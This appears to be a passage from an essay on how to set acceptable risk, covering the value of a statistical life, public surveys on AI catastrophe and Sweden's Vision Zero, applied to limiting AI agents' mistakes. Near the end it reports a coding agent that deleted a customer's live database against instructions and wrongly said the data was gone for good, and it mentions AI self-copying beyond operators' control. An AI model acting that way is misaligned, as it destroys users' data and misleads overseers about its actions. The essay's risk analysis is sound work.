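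An AI disaster could pose a different problem, because the risk to each person might be small even though the total loss would be enormous. If an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people, the expected harm is 8,000 deaths a year, or about $114 billion at the American VSL. That is only $14 per person, so the limit on what individuals can pay does not apply. But this calculation treats a one-in-a-million chance of extinction as no worse than 8,000 separate accidental deaths each year, which would leave nearly everyone alive and would not prevent future generations.

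Economists can give extra weight to very large losses or count future people. Wage studies can't supply either number, because they measure only how workers weigh risks to themselves. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that if the probability of disasters falls slowly enough as they get worse, the expected loss has no upper limit, and under a cost-benefit test it would be worth giving up almost anything to avoid it. The economist William Nordhaus replied that this happens only under special assumptions about how likely such disasters are and how people value near-total losses. Nobody has the data to settle whether those assumptions hold for an AI catastrophe. This is a good reason to keep a separate limit for mass-casualty events, as regulators in several industries do, rather than rely on one total.

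### Unknown probabilities

Expected harm can't be calculated without a probability. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues set out the same formula but produced no estimate, because there was too little evidence. They also designed their proposed minimum standard for cyber risk not to depend on the dollar figures. It would require stronger safeguards once a model could complete a standard simulated attack from start to finish at a rate distinguishable from zero. This is a capability threshold, and the pricing serves mainly to explain why crossing it matters.

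Economists can partly answer this by working backwards. USDOT's analysts can divide a rule's cost by the number of deaths it would prevent and ask whether the resulting price per death is plausible. The same approach works for an unknown probability. Suppose deploying an AI system would bring benefits of $10 million a year but might cause an incident that killed 50 people. At $14.2 million per death, the incident would be a loss of $710 million, so the break-even probability is $10 million ÷ $710 million, or about one in 71 a year. If the experts' estimates run from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the deployment passes at every estimate, so they don't have to agree on one. If the estimates run from one in ten to one in 10,000, the calculation doesn't settle the question.

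### Who gains and who is harmed

With a single VSL, analysts assign the same value to a poor person's death as to a rich person's, but they still value some travellers' time more than others'. Caltrans lists the federal value of business travel as $37.20 an hour, so a road used only by business travellers would break even at about 368,000 hours saved per death, rather than 628,000. Higher speeds are therefore easier to justify where travellers' time is valued more highly, even if the pedestrians at risk are the same.

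The test also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. USDOT acknowledges that a project can make some people worse off while producing a net benefit, and encourages applicants to describe such effects. It doesn't recommend giving more weight to people on low incomes, because that would require detailed data about who ultimately gains and pays. It also says that using national average values partly or fully deals with the problem. Averages help with differences in income, but not with the divide between drivers and pedestrians.

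In the 1930s the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks offered a more general defence of adding up gains and losses. They argued that a change makes society richer if the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, and that governments can redistribute the gains separately. Economists add that someone who loses from one project will probably gain from others. They also point out that nobody knows in advance who will die, so each person accepts a small risk in return for a small benefit. This reasoning is reasonable for a highway whose users bear most of the danger. It is weaker when the same people keep bearing the risk and nobody actually compensates them.

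The acceptable error rate for the customer-support agent depends heavily on whose losses the company counts. Suppose approving a case closure takes an account manager ten seconds, staff time costs $40 an hour, and a wrong closure costs the company $40 to repair. Turning off confirmation then saves the company money if it causes less than one extra wrong closure in 360. If the company also counts a $160 loss to the merchant from each wrong closure, the limit falls to one in 1,800. The company could meet even the stricter limit without compensating the merchant.

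## What choices reveal and what people say they want

American officials infer the value of a statistical life from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, while British officials rely mainly on surveys. Economists call the first kind of valuation, inferred from what people or governments do, a revealed preference, and the second, taken from what they say, a stated preference. The $160 loss to the merchant in the customer-support example was an assumption, and a company that wanted a real figure would have to watch what merchants do or ask them. Researchers have argued since the late 1960s over which method is better, because the two often give different answers.

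### Reading risk from accident records

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr used accident statistics to estimate how much risk people find acceptable. He assumed that national records show consistent patterns in the deaths people accept from technology, and that these patterns last long enough to guide decisions about new technologies. He concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from ones imposed on them, and that acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit. If that held for AI agents, a merchant who never chose to deal with one would be entitled to a limit 1,000 times stricter than an account manager who chose to.

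In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) fitted curves to Starr's data and got different results. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of benefit for voluntary activities and with the sixth power for involuntary ones. Curves with such different exponents cross, so no single ratio separates them. The involuntary curve also rested on only three usable points: cars, airlines and electric power. Starr had put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen estimated about $100 from the industry's output. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold disagreement about the benefit becomes a thousandfold disagreement about the acceptable risk.

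Otway and Cohen also objected to the method itself. Accident records show how many people died, but people decide based on the risk they perceive, which nobody recorded. They may also take up an activity for reasons that have little to do with safety. Starr had noted that more people travelled by car as driving became safer. But disposable incomes roughly quadrupled while car travel rose about sevenfold, so many people may simply have become able to afford a car.

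In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and give an acceptable level of risk for each. The participants thought most current risks were too high, and saw little systematic relationship between an activity's current risk and its benefit. This undermines Starr's assumption that society has already reached a balance of risk and benefit that it is content with. But the participants did accept higher risks from more beneficial activities, which is consistent with Starr's principle.

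The sample was small and unusually civic-minded, and its members gave up nothing by calling a risk too high. Still, their answers depended on more than the number of deaths. Fischhoff's *Acceptable Risk* lists several other factors, including whether people know about a risk, whether they accept it voluntarily, whether anyone compensates them and what the alternatives are. All of these make the merchant's risk less acceptable. A deployer who looked only at the rate of wrong closures would miss these reasons for the merchant to object even to a low rate.

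### What states accepted for 65 mph

In 1987 the federal government let states raise the speed limit on rural interstates from 55 to 65 mph. *Using mandated speed limits to measure the value of a statistical life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) uses this change to estimate how states traded time against deaths. The higher limit raised speeds by about 4%, or 2.5 mph, and fatality rates by roughly 35%. Travellers saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost, worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars at the average hourly wage.

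Since the 2.5 mph rise was a 4% increase, drivers had been averaging about 62.5 mph under the 55 mph limit. At 65 mph they would save about two seconds a mile, or 62,000 hours over 100 million vehicle-miles. At 125,000 hours per death, and ignoring passengers, that saving corresponds to half an extra death. Half a death is a 35% increase if about 1.4 people had been dying per 100 million miles. The higher speed therefore saved a driver too little time to notice on a short trip, and it greatly increased a small risk.

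The $1.54 million is an upper bound because a state that raised its limit must have valued the hours saved more than the lives lost, which puts its VSL below that figure. The choice doesn't show how far below, since a state that valued a life at $200,000 would have made the same choice as one that valued it at $1.5 million. By the same reasoning, a state that kept the 55 mph limit supplies a lower bound. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's 2002 working paper, based on 21 adopting states with complete data, also estimated the VSL itself from differences in which states adopted the higher limit. The estimates were generally below $1.54 million but very imprecise.

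Counting injuries would lower the bound, because the states accepted those too. Other benefits, such as drivers' relief at no longer breaking the law, would raise it.

Today's federal values require saving about 628,000 hours to justify one death, five times what these states accepted. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's estimate of $1.54 million in 1997 dollars is about $3 million in 2024 dollars, compared with an official value of a statistical life of $13.7 million. They put the sampling error at roughly a third of their estimate. Adding twice that error would raise the bound to only about $5 million in 2024 dollars.

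One explanation for the gap is that legislators didn't know how much risk they were accepting, because researchers measured the 35% increase only afterwards. If legislators had expected fatality rates to rise by 7%, they would have expected to save 625,000 hours per death, a tradeoff consistent with the current federal VSL. Some economists doubt that the policy increased deaths overall. In 1994, Charles Lave and Patrick Elias argued that total fatality rates fell by 3% to 5% in states that raised the limit, because traffic moved onto interstates from more dangerous roads and police could patrol elsewhere.

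A legislature's vote is also weak evidence of what the public wants. Drivers who wanted to go faster could tell their representatives, while the people who would die as a result didn't know to object. Governments are also inconsistent about risk. The essay *Risk Within Reason* argues that society overreacts to some threats to life, such as traces of carcinogens, and does too little about others, including cars. A researcher would therefore infer a low value of life from highway policy and a high one from chemical regulation, although the same voters elected the officials responsible for both.

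### Pay for dangerous work

Wage studies avoid part of this problem because the worker who accepts the danger also receives the money. But it is hard to separate pay for danger from pay for everything else. Otway and Cohen cite guides to industrial pay in which job hazards account for at most 10% of a wage. They also found that larger coal mines generally paid more than smaller ones, although the smaller mines had higher accident rates. Modern researchers compare workers with similar education and jobs, but their estimates still depend on which differences they measure.

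Publication bias can make the average estimate too high. A researcher who finds that dangerous jobs pay no more than safe ones may conclude that the study failed and not publish it, while one who finds a large premium publishes it. In 2012 Chris Doucouliagos and colleagues estimated that correcting for this would cut the average VSL from wage studies by 70% to 80%. That would reduce the official $13.7 million to between $2.7 million and $4.1 million, about what the speed-limit evidence suggests.

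But the correction probably doesn't fully apply to the official figure. In 2015 the economist Kip Viscusi found that studies using a more complete American count of workplace deaths gave higher values after correction, and that these values were statistically compatible with the ones agencies used. USDOT had chosen its nine studies from that group. Publication bias may explain some of the gap with the speed-limit estimate, but what legislators knew and whom they listened to probably matter too.

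### What Australians say about AI

No legislature has yet made a choice about advanced AI with data comparable to the crash data available for roads. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) says that uses such as emergency response and clinical triage also lack an accident record or social consensus from which to derive an acceptable failure rate, and proposes structured public deliberation as a remedy. AI companies have done little of this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades developers partly on whether they consult the public or regulators about acceptable risk, gave at least one of them 0% on that criterion.

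Surveys are a cheaper substitute. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians, 94% of whom expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI development by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported a 50-year delay. Half would not accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Noetel, a psychologist at the university, uses these results to argue for regulation specific to AI.

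The airline result is hard to turn into a threshold. Flying is the safest technology most people know well, and people give up nothing by asking for AI to match it. Fischhoff's participants also wanted most existing technologies to be safer. Unless a regulator knows how many Australians would also demand airline-level safety from cars or hospitals, it can't tell whether they want AI to be unusually safe or want everything to be that safe.

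The question about delay is more informative because it includes a tradeoff, and support for the delay need not reflect extreme caution. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity. Reducing its probability by 4.5 percentage points would cut each person's risk of death by 0.45 points, which is worth about $62,000 at the official VSL of $13.7 million, or $6,200 for each year of delay. This is only a rough guide, because the VSL is estimated from smaller risks. But anyone who expected advanced AI to be worth less than $6,200 a year to them would have an ordinary cost-benefit reason to wait.

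Refusing the 1% risk is harder to explain this way. Someone with 40 years left to live would lose 0.4 years on average from a 1% chance of death and gain 20 from the offer. Americans already face about a 1% lifetime risk of dying in a road crash, for benefits much smaller than 20 extra years of life. But road deaths happen one at a time, and the rest of society carries on. Respondents may have been thinking of future generations, or of other people who hadn't agreed to the gamble. They may also have doubted that anyone would deliver the benefits, since only 23% trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety. A regulator would want to know which concern led people to refuse, because distrust of the companies calls for outside checks, while concern for future generations calls for a strict limit on extinction risk whoever is in charge.

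The answers a survey offers also affect its results. When Noetel's respondents had to choose, 74% worried that the government would regulate AI too little and 26% that it would regulate too much. Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026), the work of a campaign for safe AI, shows that including a middle option can change such figures. Australians' most popular choice was a balanced approach that keeps people safe and enables innovation. When the foundation removed that option and offered only minimal or strict rules, 69% chose strict rules. This is good evidence that more Australians lean towards caution than away from it, but not that 69% want strict rules when they have other options.

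Other surveys support the general direction. Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (2026) reports a poll by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in which 65% said AI's potential risks to society outweigh its benefits, up from 52% in 2024. Australians are among the most worried about AI in international surveys, so their answers may not represent other countries.

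*AI Sentiment Index Australia and New Zealand* (2026), a survey by the consultancy EY, found that about three quarters of Australians had used AI in the past six months. This is consistent with their stated fears, because a person who gives up a chatbot loses all of its benefit and makes almost no difference to the risk of a catastrophe. Their use of AI shows that it is worth having for them, but it is almost no evidence of how much risk they would accept for society.

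### How AI became 4,000 times riskier than flying

Noetel compares Australians' wish for AI to be as safe as flying with expert forecasts, and concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying. The article puts commercial aviation at one death per 30 million passenger flights, or about 150 deaths a year. Multiplying that by 4,000 gives 600,000 deaths a year, which is consistent with the article's comparison to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

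The article doesn't show how the forecasts produce that total, but its range of 2% to 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 matches the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament. Forecasters with strong track records gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity, including a 0.38% chance of extinction. A 0.38% chance of 8 billion deaths is about 30 million expected deaths. The remaining 1.75%, counted at the minimum of 800 million deaths, adds 14 million. Spread over 75 years, the total is about 590,000 deaths a year, or 3,900 times the aviation figure. The same calculation using the estimates of the tournament's AI experts, 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, gives a ratio of about 28,000, close to the 30,000 that Noetel reports for AI experts.

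If this reconstruction is right, about two thirds of the headline figure comes from the 0.38% chance of extinction. The comparison is also between deaths that investigators have counted and a forecast averaged over most of a century. AI is not killing 600,000 people a year now, although the article describes this as the level of risk Australians "currently face". People who want AI to be as safe as a plane may also be thinking of product malfunctions rather than human extinction.

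Expert forecasts vary too widely for the exact ratio to mean much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The audience at the Harvard event it studied gave a median of about 50%, though many of them presumably came because the subject worried them.

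At 150 deaths a year, aviation would kill 11,250 people in 75 years. A one-in-700,000 chance that AI kills everyone by 2100 has about the same expected toll. Anyone who thinks extinction from AI is more likely than that should agree that AI falls short of airline safety by this measure, whether the ratio is 40 or 4,000.

### Asking people how much risk they would take

Developers who want an agent to match its user's caution face a smaller version of the same problem. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews the methods economists use to measure risk attitudes, meaning how people weigh bad outcomes against good ones of the same expected value. It recommends against relying on hypothetical gambles, which are among the most common methods.

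In a well-known version by the economists Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people make ten choices between a safer gamble that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the larger payment rises from one in ten on the first line to certainty on the last. Someone who cared only about the average payment would switch to the riskier gamble on the fifth line, where its average first becomes the higher of the two. Someone who waits until the seventh line accepts a lower average payment in exchange for safety, and the longer they wait, the more they give up.

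Holt and Laury found in 2002 that people were more cautious when payments were real than when they were hypothetical. With real payments, people also became more cautious as the amounts rose, while hypothetical choices changed little. A user who says they would let an agent gamble with $10,000 may therefore object when it does. Applied to AI catastrophes, this suggests that surveys understate people's caution. But surveys usually overstate what people would pay for a public benefit. The Queensland question about delay involves both a gamble and a price, so the direction of the error is unclear.

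Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a review by Holt and Laury which found that the method of measuring risk aversion also affected how participants ranked from most to least risk-averse. Rescaling one method's scores wouldn't resolve this difference, because it would leave the ranking unchanged.

Asking people directly about their attitude to risk works better. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, Thomas Dohmen and colleagues asked people to rate their general willingness to take risks. The answers were fairly reliable and predicted what people did in experiments with real money. Attitudes to risk in different areas, such as driving, health and finance, correlated with one another at about 0.5, so a person's general answer is only a rough guide to each area. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest using a similar scale from 0 to 10 to sort users into broad groups. An agent planning an international trip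 might send the most cautious group to the airport six hours early and the least cautious one hour early, then adjust to what each user does.

This works for choosing among ready-made settings, but it can't supply a threshold. A score of 3 shows that someone is more cautious than a person who scores 7, but it doesn't show whether they would accept one wrong case closure in 200 or one in 2,000. People give the least consistent answers to the questions that would produce such a number.

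### Which evidence to use

Choices deserve the most weight when the people making them understand the risk, bear it themselves and have a real alternative. Workers in dangerous jobs meet these conditions only partly, but better than the legislators who voted for 65 mph speed limits. People who approve nearly all of a coding agent's requests often don't know what they are allowing, and the merchant whose case an agent closes has made no choice about the risk.

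Where there are no informed choices to study, as with AI catastrophes, surveys are the main evidence. They are more reliable for the direction of people's preferences than for their size, and for differences people can easily picture. EY found that Australians and New Zealanders were most open to AI acting on its own in routine, reversible tasks. As the stakes rose, they preferred AI to assist a person, or wanted no AI. This supports a stricter threshold for irreversible actions but doesn't show how much stricter it should be.

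For everyday errors, a deployer can often create the missing choice. Suppose the customer-support company offers, for $12 a year, to have a person check each closure, which cuts wrong closures from one in 200 to one in 1,000. A merchant with 20 cases a year would avoid 0.08 wrong closures a year on average, paying $150 for each one avoided. If such merchants understand the offer, those who accept must value avoiding a wrong closure at $150 or more, and those who decline must value it at $150 or less. The company could narrow the range by varying the fee, much as Ashenfelter and Greenstone tried to do by comparing states.

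The answer would still depend on where the company starts. If it checked every closure by default and offered merchants $12 a year to give that up, some who would never have paid the fee would probably refuse the money. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that people typically ask much more to sell something than they would pay to buy it. So the company has to decide whether merchants are already entitled to a careful check before it can measure how much they value one.

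## Vision Zero and limits set by what people can survive

In October 1997 Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal that eventually no one will die or suffer serious injury on the roads. Under Swedish law, the authorities owe pedestrians a street where they can survive a collision, even if drivers would pay more for a faster street than pedestrians would pay for a slower one. Drivers may go faster only if engineers find a way to keep collisions survivable.

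### What Sweden decided

*The Vision Zero and its Consequences* (Belin, Johansson and colleagues, 1997) contains an English extract from the government memorandum behind the decision. In the early 1990s, 44.6 Swedish pedestrians died per billion kilometres walked, compared with 5.8 car drivers per billion kilometres driven, 0.07 people on trains and nobody on commercial flights. Railways and airlines had built their systems so that one person's mistake rarely killed anyone, while roads depended on all users making the right decision every time.

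The memorandum therefore gives ultimate responsibility for safety to the people who design the system. Road users must follow the rules, but if they don't know them, or are unwilling or unable to follow them, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths. *Vision Zero*, a page from the Swedish Transport Administration (Trafikverket), counts vehicle manufacturers, legislators, commercial transport operators, the police and the bodies that manage roads as designers.

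Seat belts are an example. Eveby and Håkansson (2024), in *Vision Zero*, report that in the mid-1990s only 40% of car occupants killed in Swedish crashes were wearing seat belts. Researchers concluded that more campaigns would achieve little, because most people who didn't wear belts already approved of them. Officials, insurers and manufacturers instead specified a seat belt reminder for cars, which later became part of Europe's car safety ratings. A 2008 study found that 97.5% of people wore belts in cars with the reminder and 85.8% in cars without it. Drivers of newer cars may be more careful anyway, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

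*Vision Zero* (Tingvall and Haworth, 1999) sets out the ethics behind the policy, which a group led by Claes Tingvall had developed. One of the paper's rules for designers is that life and health can "never be exchanged for other benefits within the society". Mobility then depends on safety. Traffic may speed up as roads and vehicles improve, but not if the higher speeds would kill people.

In practice, the rule is less absolute than it sounds. The memorandum gives no date for Sweden to reach zero and no estimate of the cost. For comparing road projects, it values preventing a death at 12.9 million kronor. Tingvall also accepted that if two measures would save the same number of lives, officials should choose the cheaper one. But under Vision Zero, officials can't use a price to conclude that the remaining deaths are acceptable.

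### From the body to the speed limit

Under Vision Zero, designers begin with the force that a person can withstand without dying or suffering lasting injury. They don't try to prevent every crash; Belin and colleagues write that accidents "can be accepted" if they don't seriously damage anyone's health. Designers can reduce the force of a crash or protect people so that they can withstand more. Speed is the most powerful control because a vehicle's energy rises with the square of its speed. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h removes 64% of that energy.

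The next step is to list the collisions that could happen at each place and find the highest speed at which people would survive them. Tingvall and Haworth give these long-term limits, assuming well-designed cars and passengers who all wear seat belts:

| Possible collision | Highest travel speed | Way to allow more |
|---|---|---|
| Car and pedestrian | 30 km/h (19 mph) | Separate crossings from traffic |
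| Two cars, side-on | 50 km/h (31 mph) | Replace the junction with a bridge or underpass |
| Two cars, head-on | 70 km/h (43 mph) | Put a barrier between directions |
| Car and roadside only | 100 km/h or more (62 mph) | Clear or cushion the roadside |

If traffic at a place moves faster than its limit, the designers must slow it down or remove the possible collision. On the invented street where the 85th-percentile speed was 37 mph, the operating speed rule produced a limit of 35 or 40 mph. If people cross that street on foot, Vision Zero produces a limit of about 20 mph, although all 20 drivers in the survey drove faster than that. The city would have to narrow the street, add raised crossings or build a separate route for pedestrians.

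Swedish engineers still use the 85th percentile, but to check whether a street's design works rather than to decide how fast traffic should go. Eveby and Håkansson describe "speed-assured" streets, which engineers design so that 85% of traffic stays below the recommended speed.

The evidence on pedestrians supports low speeds, but it doesn't show a sharp line at 30 km/h. In 2011 Brian Tefft of the AAA Foundation, an American road-safety charity, used crashes from the 1990s to estimate that a pedestrian's average risk of death was 10% at an impact speed of 23 mph (37 km/h), 25% at 32 mph (51 km/h) and 50% at 42 mph (68 km/h). In 2009 Erik Rosén and Ullrich Sander found that the risk in German crashes was more than five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h. Some older studies gave much higher risks at each speed because their samples contained too many severe crashes, so the steep rise is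 better established than the exact percentages.

Tefft's figures for severe injury are harder to reconcile with a limit of 30 km/h. The risk was 10% at 16 mph and 25% at 23 mph, so more than one in ten pedestrians hit at 30 km/h (19 mph) would be severely injured. Many drivers brake first, so most impacts are slower than the speed limit. Tefft also found that a 70-year-old hit at 25 mph faced about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph. The Swedish memorandum calls for streets designed around the most vulnerable users, which on these figures might mean a limit below 30 km/h. Even a limit based on what the body can withstand therefore involves a judgement about which small risks to treat as zero.

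### Sweden's results

Sweden recorded 203 road deaths in 2025, the fewest since the Second World War, according to the official statistics in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). That is 61% below the preliminary count of 525 for 1996, the year before Sweden adopted Vision Zero. The comparison slightly overstates the fall, because the statistics have excluded suicides since 2010. Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025) reports 21 suicides in 2024, and including them reduces the fall from 1996 to 2024 from 59% to 55%.

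Not all of this is due to Vision Zero. Belin and colleagues report that deaths had already fallen by 37% between 1989 and 1995, mainly because traffic stopped growing and fewer young people were driving. Deaths hardly fell in the first years after 1997. The government had set a target of at most 270 deaths in 2007, but Trafikverket's *Regeringsuppdrag en samlad redovisning av trafiksäkerhetsarbetet* gives a preliminary figure of 519 for 2003 and calls the pace unsatisfactory. Britain, which continued to weigh safety measures by their costs and benefits, cut its road deaths by about 55% between 1997 and 2024.

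The evidence for Sweden's road designs is stronger than the evidence for the Vision Zero slogan. Engineers converted many ordinary rural roads to a "2+1" layout, in which the middle lane periodically switches direction and a barrier divides oncoming traffic. A road that is already 13 metres wide can be converted without widening. Arne Carlsson of VTI, Sweden's road research institute, found in 2009 that these conversions cut deaths by roughly three quarters. Sweden now reserves limits above 80 km/h for roads with such barriers, except where traffic is light. In 2025 the deadliest roads were those with limits of 70 and 80 km/h. Few people died on the fastest roads, which also have fewer junctions and no pedestrians, but keeping such hazards away from fast traffic is part of the same method.

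Sweden had the lowest road death rate in the European Union in 2025, at 20 per million people, according to the European Road Safety Charter's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*. To meet its next target of at most 133 deaths in 2030, it would have to cut deaths by a third in five years. Eveby and Håkansson report that the transport administration expects this to be difficult.

### Cities that reached zero and cities that took the name

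Helsinki, a city of almost 700,000 people, had no road deaths between July 2024 and July 2025. More than half of its streets had a limit of 30 km/h, and the city had spent decades narrowing streets and improving crossings. Luck probably helped, since a city that averages three deaths a year has about a 5% chance of a year with none. But Helsinki had around 30 deaths a year in the 1980s, when a year with none would have been practically impossible. Hoboken, a dense New Jersey city of about 60,000 people, went more than seven years without a road death after January 2017. It had cleared parked cars from corners so drivers and pedestrians could see each other.

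Los Angeles adopted Vision Zero in 2015, when 186 people died on its streets, and aimed to reach zero deaths by 2025. More than 300 people died each year from 2022 to 2024. The city's programme was working against a nationwide rise in deaths over this period and against the operating speed rule. California law generally prevented police from enforcing limits with radar unless a recent speed survey supported them, and in 2018 Los Angeles raised the limit on roughly 100 miles of streets to meet that condition.

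A city can use the name Vision Zero and still treat road users as the main problem, as New York did. In 2017 its police confiscated more than 900 electric bikes, mostly from immigrant delivery workers, although the bikes had caused few injuries. The researcher Do Jun Lee argued that the city was using Vision Zero to justify this policing. Measures like these don't reduce the force of a car hitting a pedestrian.

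The successful places changed enough streets to make fast driving difficult where people walk. They also had advantages such as good public transport and compact centres, so another city might not get the same results from the same measures. Setting a goal of zero deaths is not enough. The European Union aims to reach zero by 2050, but the European Road Safety Charter's *Europe is moving at two speeds on road safety* (2026) reports that deaths have fallen 15% since 2019, compared with the 31% needed to stay on course.

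### Arguments over zero

Many critics object that zero is unattainable. In interviews with 20 Swedish local politicians responsible for road safety, published in 2005, most called Vision Zero important but unrealistic. Psychologists have found that people try harder as goals get more difficult, but give up when a goal is plainly out of reach. Defenders reply that governments pursue other goals they will never fully achieve. Police forces, for example, don't aim for an economically optimal number of killings. Sweden's record also gives little support to the fear that people will give up, because the country kept installing barriers after missing its 2007 target by a wide margin.

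A more serious objection is that the money could save more lives elsewhere. In *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999), the Norwegian road-safety researcher Rune Elvik designed a hypothetical programme that would cut Norway's road deaths from about 300 a year to 90. People in poorer societies die younger, so Elvik estimated how large a loss of national income leads to one extra death. If every 25 million kroner of lost income leads to one death, the programme would cause about 1,355 deaths a year from other causes, compared with the 210 it would prevent.

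That figure was the lowest of Elvik's estimates, which ran up to 317 million kroner. The 1,355 deaths imply a loss of about 34 billion kroner a year. At 317 million kroner per death, the same loss would cause only about 107 deaths, so the programme would save around 100 lives overall. Critics add that money spent on barriers becomes someone else's income, and that the link between national income and lifespan depends on much else, including how equal incomes are. The principle still holds, since a health service could sometimes save more people with the same money. But the calculation doesn't show that Vision Zero would kill people.

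Vision Zero and cost-benefit analysis also differ less in practice than they appear to. In a separate report, Elvik (1999) found that measures whose benefits exceeded their costs could prevent about 180 deaths a year in Norway. If the two reports are comparable, those measures would save most of the 210 lives that the full programme would. Governments were falling well short of both standards. Norway later adopted Vision Zero and, partly because cars had become safer, recorded 93 road deaths in 2020, close to the number Elvik had expected under the full programme.

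Other critics defend mobility for its own sake. Richard Allsop, a British transport researcher, wrote in 2005 that "living is much more than just keeping safe". The Norwegian researcher Beate Elvebakk pointed out that societies accept deaths from skiing and swimming because people choose those activities. But choice is a weak justification for fast traffic, because many people have to use the roads to get to work, and speeding drivers endanger others who did not choose the risk.

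Defenders also say that Vision Zero allows trade-offs as temporary compromises, to be replaced as soon as something safer is possible, so it would not require closing every road immediately. But a compromise that lasts for decades kills as many people in that time as a permanent one would. Vision Zero still requires officials to respond to a death by looking for a way to prevent the next one, while a cost-benefit rule lets them conclude that the road is performing as intended.

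### Making an agent's mistakes survivable

A deployer can apply the same method to an AI agent by asking what loss the affected people could recover from and restricting the agent so that its mistakes cause no greater loss. Suppose the customer-support company notifies merchants whenever the agent closes a case and lets them reopen it within 30 days by replying. Most wrong closures are then only a nuisance. But if a case concerns a payment dispute with a seven-day deadline, a merchant who replies on the tenth day has already lost the dispute. For such cases, the company has the same two options as the road engineer. It can slow the agent down by having a person check the closures, or it can keep the agent away from these cases.

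Limiting what an agent can access works like putting a barrier between lanes. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to change nothing. The agent reported that the data was gone for good, but Lemkin restored it. Replit then began to separate the databases its agents use for development from the live ones. Under Vision Zero, designers should respond to a failed rule with this kind of change, because a firmer instruction would have left the agent just as able to delete the data.

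The barrier has to be out of the agent's reach. A backup is little protection if the agent's login can also delete it, or if the last good copy expires before anyone notices the damage. Spending caps can also fail. A company might decide it can absorb $500 a day in mistaken refunds and cap its agent at that amount. But if it runs 10,000 copies of the agent, each with its own $500 cap, a shared fault could cost $5 million in a day, so the company also needs a cap on the total.

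Designing for survivable mistakes can mean accepting more of them. Roundabouts tend to have more crashes than junctions with traffic lights, but far fewer people die in them, because the cars are moving slowly. By the same reasoning, a deployer might prefer an agent that often files documents in the wrong folder to one that rarely makes mistakes but deletes the originals when it does. This approach also means relying less on users' attention. Anthropic's testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, which suggests that telling people to read permission prompts more carefully would help about as little as the seat-belt campaigns did.

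The method has gaps when applied to agents. Human bodies are similar enough for engineers to measure what they withstand, but a loss that one merchant barely notices could close another's business. A deployer who follows the Swedish memorandum would design for the weaker merchant. Few people look for ways to defeat road barriers, whereas an attacker who takes control of an agent will search for any permission the deployer forgot to restrict. Vision Zero also deliberately leaves out minor injuries, but thousands of small, recoverable errors can add up to a large loss, so a deployer still needs to limit how often they happen.

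### Harms with no survivable version

Delay and narrow access can make many harmful actions survivable. A mistaken email does no damage if the system holds it for ten minutes and someone cancels it. Nobody can take back a leaked medical record, but a hospital can let an agent open only one patient's file at a time, so that a leak harms one person instead of thousands. These precautions fail when the harm keeps growing after the original mistake, as with a released pathogen, a computer worm, or an AI system that copies itself beyond its operators' control.

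Vision Zero offers little help with such harms, because it relies on learning from accidents. Tingvall and Haworth's second rule is that after every death or serious injury, designers must take the steps needed to avoid a similar event. Sweden had hundreds of road deaths a year to learn from. If an AI system caused a pandemic, designers would learn from it only after millions of deaths, and they could not learn from human extinction at all.

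Some campaigners therefore want outright bans. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people backed at its launch in September 2025, urged governments to agree on bans by the end of 2026, such as bans on giving AI systems control of nuclear weapons or letting them copy or improve themselves without human control. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which prohibit some risks as intolerable instead of trying to manage them.

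Other proposals with similar language are less absolute. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that a developer's plans must include refusing to release a model that comes close to an intolerable risk. But they define these risks as intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so a developer with good enough safeguards could go ahead, whereas a ban on landmines makes no exception for good design. They recommend a margin of safety because nobody can measure these risks precisely.

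Banning an action also works better than banning an outcome. No developer can guarantee that its model will never contribute to a pandemic, so a law against that outcome would either forbid every capable model or leave open how small the chance must be. Developers can obey a rule against connecting an agent to equipment that makes DNA, and inspectors can check whether they do. Similarly, the goal of Swedish road policy is zero deaths, but the rule engineers have to follow is that a busy road without a median barrier can't have a speed limit above 80 km/h.

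Such rules are easiest to justify where the possible harm is enormous and irreversible and a ban gives up little. Keeping AI agents out of nuclear launch decisions gives up almost nothing that anyone wants, but barring them from every task in which a mistake could kill someone would give up much more. Ambulance dispatchers, for example, already make mistakes that kill patients, and an agent that made fewer would save lives even though its own errors would kill some patients.

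## Judging a machine against a human driver

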